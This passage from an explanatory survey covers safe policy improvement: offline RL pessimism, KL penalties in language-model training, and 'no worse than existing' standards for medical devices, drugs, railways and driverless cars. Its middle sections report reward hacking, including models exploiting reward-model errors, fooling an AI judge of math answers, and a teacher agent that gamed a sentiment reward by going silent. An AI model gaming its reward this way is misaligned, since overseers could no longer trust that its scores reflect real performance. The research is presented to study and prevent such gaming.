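Another cautious approach keeps the new policy within the logged data but doesn't require it to resemble the old policy's typical behavior. Many offline algorithms do this through *pessimism*, assigning low values to actions that might lead outside the data.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that staying close to the old policy can matter more than the reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On some datasets, the agents still performed well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

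In their explanation, pessimism makes an agent try to stay within the data for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. Some datasets also have a helpful bias, so that staying within them means behaving well. In the hopper task, for example, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and a recorded run ends when it falls. An agent that tries to stay within the data therefore learns not to fall, whatever reward it is trained on.

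The results depended heavily on this bias:

| Data | Helpful bias | Results with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random or medium-quality; walker, medium-quality | Strong, because a fall ends the run | The two provably pessimistic algorithms generally did well |
| Walker and half-cheetah, expert | Strong, because nearly all the recorded behavior is good | All five algorithms reached expert level |
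| Hopper and walker, mixed from many policies | Weaker, because there are many ways to stay within the data | Generally worse than with the true reward |
| Half-cheetah, other data | None from run length, because every run lasts 1,000 steps | Mostly no better than the recorded behavior or an imitation of it |

On the half-cheetah dataset that mixed medium-quality and expert runs, performance fell as the rewards became more misleading. Li and colleagues also tried 15 tasks in which a robot arm must reach a goal, such as opening a drawer. On these tasks, the two most pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally matched or beat plain imitation, even with wrong rewards. The other algorithms were less reliable, and one of them, conservative Q-learning, failed almost completely on the walker data when its rewards were wrong.

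ATAC and PSPI also kept the hopper and walker from falling for longer, regardless of the reward, which is more relevant to safety. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the data cover only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data will, with high probability, visit only safe states, even if the reward doesn't account for safety.

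Li and colleagues tested this on a benchmark that labels unsafe steps with a cost. They deleted every step with a cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without giving the algorithms any information about safety. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized safe-learning method on each task, even though those methods were given all the data and the cost limit. Costs were low except in tasks that required moving in a circle, where the other methods also did poorly. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

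The experiments are strong evidence that a cautious learner can avoid harms missing from its reward. They are weaker evidence about harms that nobody measured, because people had already shaped the data around harms they had identified. Someone decided that a fall should end the run, and when training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the final step of each run that ended in a fall. In the benchmark test, they could delete the unsafe steps only because someone had labeled them.

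Harmful actions stay in the log if nobody notices the harm. The boiler's log contains thousands of firings with method B, so a learner that stays within the log can still use B every time. It can also repeat any other harmful action that the old controller took often. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can also conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behavior.

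Their results also complicate the usual advice to collect varied data. Compared with a log from one careful policy, a log from many different policies gives SPI methods better coverage and allows larger improvements, but it also gives the new policy more ways to do harm while staying within the data.

### Limits on language models

Developers of language models rely on closeness every day. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit errors in it. Training on human preferences therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

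objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The *KL divergence* is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new model than under the reference. It is measured in *nats*, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

KL divergence is an average over responses, so a small value doesn't prevent a few responses from becoming much more likely. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response 1 time in 2,000. With a divergence of 0.1 nats, the new model could give that response up to about 3 percent of the time. If every response were limited to at most e^0.1 (about 1.1) times its original probability, the harmful one would stay rarer than 1 in 1,800.

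The penalty also can't tell a harmful change from a harmless one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, makes this point with the formula for the best policy under the penalty, in which each output's probability is proportional to

(probability under the reference) × exp(reward / β)

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference, only their rewards determine which becomes more likely. With β = 0.1, an output whose reward is 1 point higher becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, even if the higher reward is a mistake.

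*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly. Suppose one in a trillion of the reference model's responses mistakenly receives a reward above one million. If the new model produces such responses one time in 100,000, its average reward rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. The new model appears to be a huge improvement even though it is no better than the reference.

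When a reward's errors are light-tailed, a small divergence from the old policy allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality can be arbitrarily high, then weakening the penalty improves true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found tails that looked light. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the best of them 1 percent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Their worst case is therefore a concern for future reward functions, and they note that a bounded reward would prevent it.

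The result undermines the promise of improvement more than it undermines the limit on harm. In the example, the new model changes its behavior in only 1 response in 100,000, so the rate of any harm can rise by at most 1 in 100,000. That limit gives little protection if a single changed response could be disastrous.

A different problem arises when the reference policy is an imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a language model only approximates the people whose writing it learned from. In situations it has never seen, a careful imitator can't rule out actions those people would never take, so it gives them some probability. Reinforcement learning can then select for these actions.

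Their proof uses an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simple ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximizes the reward. The past data can't count against it, because the event hasn't happened yet. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 extra bits, this explanation has about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. A policy that follows it after the event diverges from the imitator by only about 14 nats over its whole lifetime. More training data barely help, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

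Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student, both based on the language model Mixtral. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent had a strict total budget of 10 or 20 nats for departing from the old policy. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Switching to silence used most of the agent's budget at the start, and staying silent used almost none. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat one in 89 percent of comparisons, and over the 10-nat one in 85 percent.

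However, 10 nats is a loose limit. It allows a policy to always behave in a way that the reference policy does only 1 time in 22,000, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never exceeds 2.3 nats. The experiment is a good argument against loose limits and against counting divergence per word instead of in total, but it doesn't show that tight limits fail.

A limit on total variation can allow acts that the old policy would never commit. Cohen and colleagues prove that if this limit is the only restriction, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward, even when the baseline is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the policy could give a 1% probability to a single act that the old policy would never choose. Limits on KL divergence or on probability ratios rule out such acts.

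As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the system asks a human for help. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. This is similar to falling back on the baseline where data are scarce. However, nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

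Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have looked for better limits than the standard penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that unless the reward is already good, a strong penalty keeps the new policy about as poor as its reference, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward's errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the usual word-by-word penalty with one on the overall distribution of responses, which leaves the model more freedom.

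Two other methods restrict the direction of change. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where the reward tends to be more accurate. This worked better than a KL penalty across varied experiments and stopped models from fooling an AI judge of mathematical answers. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models that learned to exploit shortcuts changed direction much more during training than models that didn't. Keeping updates within directions taken from a clean run delayed the exploitation. Both methods address errors in the reward but don't limit how much more likely an arbitrary harm can become.

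*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that periodically replacing the reference model during training leads to regions where the reward is more accurate. But each replacement also resets the baseline against which changes are limited. If each stage can make a harm at most twice as likely as the stage before, after ten stages it could be up to 1,024 times as likely as under the original model.

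## How has "no worse than what we have" worked as a safety standard elsewhere?

Regulators in several fields accept a new product or system if it is about as safe as one already in use. Their records cover decades of real injuries, which simulated mazes can't provide. In the United States, a newly accepted medical device can also become the comparison for a later one, much as a rolling baseline moves from one learned policy to the next.

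### Medical devices

Until 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally didn't review medical devices before they went on sale. A law passed that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), Congress meant high-risk devices to go through *premarket approval*, which requires evidence that a device is safe and effective. The manufacturer of a moderate-risk device only had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it, under a provision called 510(k), and show that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the law. The new device could then enter the market on the same terms as the old one.

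The older device in a 510(k) comparison is called the *predicate*. Since 1990, a predicate can itself be a device that passed such a comparison. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety. By 2011, about a third of devices reached the market this way and 1 percent through premarket approval. Most of the others were exempt from review.

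The Institute of Medicine committee examined the process at the FDA's request and concluded that, with some exceptions, it is not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. An FDA finding of equivalence means that a device is as safe as its predicate, but nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale in 1976, to which all later comparisons trace back. Very few devices failed the comparison. In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, according to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA found 99.5 percent of the devices with new technology substantially equivalent to a predicate. Manufacturers may have submitted only good devices, but the committee found too little information about devices in use to judge.

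*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the comparisons behind the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant, back to their beginning. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry includes 95 devices spanning more than five decades, 52 of them versions of the hip socket. The ancestry branches because a manufacturer can claim equivalence to pieces of several earlier devices.

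Two months after the clearance, the Australian registry of joint replacements reported that patients with the ASR XL often needed a second operation. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent needed one within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) counts more than 500,000 American patients with metal-on-metal hips of all makes. One type had a failure rate of nearly 50 percent at six years.

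Manufacturers had tested metal-on-metal hip implants for wear in the laboratory. When researchers later examined more than 2,000 failed implants, the parts had worn more than those tests predicted, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. Engineers already knew how to measure wear, but they had tested for it under milder conditions than those in some patients' bodies. In some patients, for example, the load fell mainly on the rim of the socket.

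In 2011, the FDA ordered the five manufacturers to study their patients. *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, 40 years after the law that created the high-risk device class. None now has it. The agency also helped develop harsher wear tests.

For most other devices, the 510(k) comparison remains. The Institute of Medicine committee wanted Congress to replace it, and thought investing further in it would be a poor use of the FDA's resources. The FDA has instead drafted advice, in *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, on choosing predicates without a design-related recall. The draft is not binding, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists it as "Under Construction". The FDA had also considered publishing a list of devices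 cleared by comparison with old predicates, but dropped its focus on age after hearing that some implants have a long history of safe use. That is a fair point, because a predicate with 30 years of safe use is better than a recent one with no record.

Recalled predicates are a more serious problem. Under the current rules, a manufacturer may cite a device that it has itself recalled, unless the FDA formally removed the device from the market or a court ruled against it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to undergo such a recall themselves (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Part of the difference may arise because some kinds of device are risky whatever their predicates. Even so, a predicate's recall is a strong warning, and the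 rules let manufacturers ignore it.

Small differences can also add up until the newest device has little in common with the oldest. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* notes that the FDA has cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, nearly all AI-enabled medical devices on the US market also came through 510(k), many with little or no clinical evaluation.

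The 510(k) process has defenders. *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* (Pilot, 2011), written for a free-market think tank, argued that increasingly burdensome regulation was driving research abroad. The Institute of Medicine committee found no data showing whether 510(k) helps or hinders innovation, and it did not see a public health crisis. It thought that long clinical use of the old devices provides "at least a level of confidence" in them. The same argument favors a heating controller that has run for ten winters. But long use of an old device justifies confidence in a new one only as far as the two are alike in the ways that matter, and nobody had checked in patients whether this was true of the ASR XL.

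### Drug trials

Drug regulators do demand evidence from patients. A *non-inferiority trial* assigns some patients to a new drug and others to an existing one, and tests whether the new drug is worse by more than a set margin. The margin corresponds to the slack, ζ. Researchers use such trials because giving patients with a serious illness a placebo is generally unethical when an effective treatment exists. A new drug may also be easier to take or have fewer side effects, which can justify a small loss of effectiveness.

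Regulators try to keep the margin tight. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes the usual rule. The new drug should typically keep at least half the benefit of the old one, and the loss should be small enough for doctors to accept. The stricter of the two limits applies.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) works through an example with two lung cancer drugs. In the trial that established docetaxel, patients without it died at an estimated 1.78 times the rate of patients who took it, but the confidence interval ran from 1.14 to 2.86. A later trial compared pemetrexed with docetaxel. With this uncertainty taken into account, a rule that the new drug must keep half the old drug's benefit would have required pemetrexed to look about 1 percent better than docetaxel to pass. A margin that seems generous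 can therefore be a strict test when the old drug's benefit is uncertain.

*Biocreep* happens when each accepted drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the standard for the next trial. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated it to see how often it would lead to the approval of a useless drug. Each sequence began with a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that cut the event rate by a third. Ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs followed, each with 500 patients per group. In the main simulations, each new drug was compared with the approved drug that had the best estimated effect. They ran 1,000 sequences for every combination of settings, and the table gives the worst rates they found. An "ineffective" drug barely beats a placebo, and a "harmful" one does worse than a placebo.

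| Conditions | Sequences that approved an ineffective drug | Sequences that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | up to 6.0% | up to 1.0% |
| Share of patients who respond falls steadily from 95% to 45% | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |
| Same fall, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the old drug | up to 48% | up to 36% |

Biocreep was rare as long as drugs kept working as well as they once had. The standard tended to move up and down from trial to trial rather than steadily fall. Choosing the comparison drug that gave a useless drug its best chance made little difference, so it is hard to gain much under these rules by picking a weak one. The analysis still linked each comparison to the original placebo trial through a chain of estimates, and it accounted for the uncertainty that built up along the way. The 510(k) process has no equivalent calculation.

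Problems arose when the old drug's effect faded. This can happen, for instance, when patients who respond well to existing drugs stop joining trials. The old drug then helps the remaining patients less than its record suggests, so matching it is weaker evidence that a new drug works. Larger trials helped only partly. Even with five times as many events per trial, up to 10.2 percent of sequences led to the approval of an ineffective drug. An outdated baseline causes the same kind of error in policy improvement, where more data can increase confidence in the wrong number.

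Everson-Stewart and Emerson also considered drugs that tended to be slightly worse than the current standard, as might happen when a company modifies an existing molecule to reduce side effects. In one setting, an ineffective drug was approved in 23 percent of sequences even with the correct analysis. In one setting that they examined closely, sequences that ended with an ineffective drug had typically begun with a placebo trial that, by chance, overstated the first drug's benefit by more than usual.

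These are simulations, and nobody knows how often biocreep happens in practice. Real trials give another reason for caution, because some patients switch treatments partway through, which makes the two groups more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. In a trial designed to find an improvement, the same switching would make the new drug's benefit harder to detect.

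For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* proposes tying each margin at least partly to the original placebo trials, not only to the latest head-to-head result. This is effectively a fixed baseline, and it has the usual weakness that the original trials cover only patients from the time they were run.

### Railways

European railways use comparison as one test among several. The railway safety standard EN 50126 includes a principle known as GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system has to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Because the comparison is overall, designers can accept more risk in one part of the system in return for less in another.

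A European Union (2013) regulation governs how railways assess the risks of a change. As Castellani (2017) describes the process, engineers first list the hazards that a significant change could create and set aside those whose risk is broadly acceptable. For the others, they can follow an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate how often accidents would happen and how severe they would be. If they choose to estimate, the result has to meet a separate safety criterion. The process also includes an independent assessment.

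Unlike a single comparison of averages, this arrangement makes engineers think about hazards one at a time and gives them another route when no good comparison exists. The second advantage has become more important. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) observes that serious accidents on European railways are very rare, while companies are introducing many new and complex techniques. If a signaling system has no close predecessor, engineers can't rely on an earlier system's record, and a trial run would be far too short to measure the new system's accident rate.

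An explicit estimate can also be wrong, because somebody has to guess the frequency of accidents that have never happened. Somebody also has to choose its criterion, and in 2013 European lawmakers were still asking for further work on which criteria to use. The low accident rate is encouraging, but it results from a whole system of engineering and operating rules, so we can't tell from it how much the comparison contributes.

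### Driverless cars

For driverless cars, the existing system is the human driver. The argument for this comparison is that human drivers do a lot of harm, so replacing them with cars that are somewhat safer would prevent some injuries. Keeping those cars off the road until they are nearly perfect would mean accepting those injuries in the meantime.

In the cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. Suppose engineers could deploy a driverless car today that has 10 percent fewer of these crashes, or wait five years for one that has 90 percent fewer. If the first car drove a billion miles a year, it would prevent about 21 serious crashes a year, or 105 over the five years, even if it never improved. Waiting makes sense only if deploying early would do more harm than that, for example by causing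 a disaster that turns the public against the technology and delays the better car.

It is hard to confirm that a car is 10 percent safer than a human driver. For serious crashes, this would take more than a billion miles of driving, even if the human rate were known exactly, so the fleet would have to be on the road before anyone could confirm that it met the standard. A large improvement is much easier to confirm, and Waymo appears to have one. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo calculates that average drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 percent less frequent.

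The figures are Waymo's own, but they rest on crash reports that federal rules require and outside researchers can check. The company adjusted the human crash rate for where in each city its cars drive. It did not raise the human rate for serious crashes to account for unreported ones, which if anything favors the human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was lower in every collision type it counted, by between 48 percent for front-to-rear crashes and 97 percent for single-vehicle crashes, so the average did not hide a worse result in any of those categories. The main limit is the setting, since the comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts have pointed to the cars' restriction to urban roads mapped in advance.

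Over the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The software could let a car slow or stop for a bus, then continue past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was extended. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that it had updated all affected cars by November 17. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says that most of the incidents the agency identified came after the update.

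This doesn't yet show that the update failed. The fleet is growing fast and drove around 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so the total number of violations could rise even if the rate fell. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

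The crash comparison could not detect cars passing school buses because there were no collisions, and so no injuries, airbag deployments or crash reports to count. The first federal investigation, in October 2025, followed a video from Atlanta. Passing a school bus is still dangerous because children may step into the road, which is why the law requires drivers to stop. An excellent driving record would not excuse a human driver who did this. A fault in shared software also affects the whole fleet until someone corrects it, while one person's careless habit affects one car.

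If regulators had kept Waymo off the road until it had no known faults, human drivers covering the same miles would have had roughly 55 more serious crashes, by Waymo's comparison. But that is no reason to tolerate the school bus violations, because requiring the cars to stop for school buses would not make them worse at avoiding other crashes. NHTSA keeps most of the benefit by letting the fleet operate while the agency pursues one specific fault through recalls.

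### Which lessons carry over to learned policies

Surgeons learned very little from knowing that a new hip implant was equivalent to one nobody had examined. A certificate that compares a new building controller with an unexamined old one is similarly uninformative. An owner who plans many updates should also keep the first controller as a reference, as the migraine researchers would keep the placebo trials.

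Experience with cars and railways supports checking for particular hazards separately. A controller could make an error as dangerous as driving past a stopped school bus, and its average return wouldn't reveal it, however large the log. The separate check can sometimes be simple. Joint registries revealed the ASR XL hip implant's high failure rate because they recorded every repeat operation, regardless of the implant used or what its manufacturer had tested. The building's owner could likewise record every burst pipe, repair and complaint, and compare them before and after the change.

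Other failures of device clearance apply less to learned policies. The FDA could clear a hip implant with no evidence from patients, whereas every safe policy improvement method requires recorded outcomes and comes with a stated probability of being wrong. An algorithm also lacks a manufacturer's commercial interest in finding a predicate that will get its product cleared, although the engineers who choose its reward and baseline may have one. Software is also much easier to withdraw than a hip implant, since reinstalling the old controller takes minutes if the owner notices a problem in time.

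The successes don't transfer directly to learned policies either. The drug trials gave the new drugs to patients, and Waymo's comparison uses miles that its own cars drove. A policy certified before its first deployment has only an estimate calculated from its predecessor's log. The good results for driverless cars therefore support a gradual rollout with close monitoring, but only weakly support trusting a certificate issued in advance.

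The harm done by waiting for more evidence also varies. Human drivers injure so many people that delaying a much safer self-driving car does serious harm. Most hip patients could already get implants that rarely needed replacing, so delaying the ASR XL for a clinical study would have done them little harm. A heating controller that saves some gas is more like the hip implant, and its owner can usually test it for another winter without losing much.
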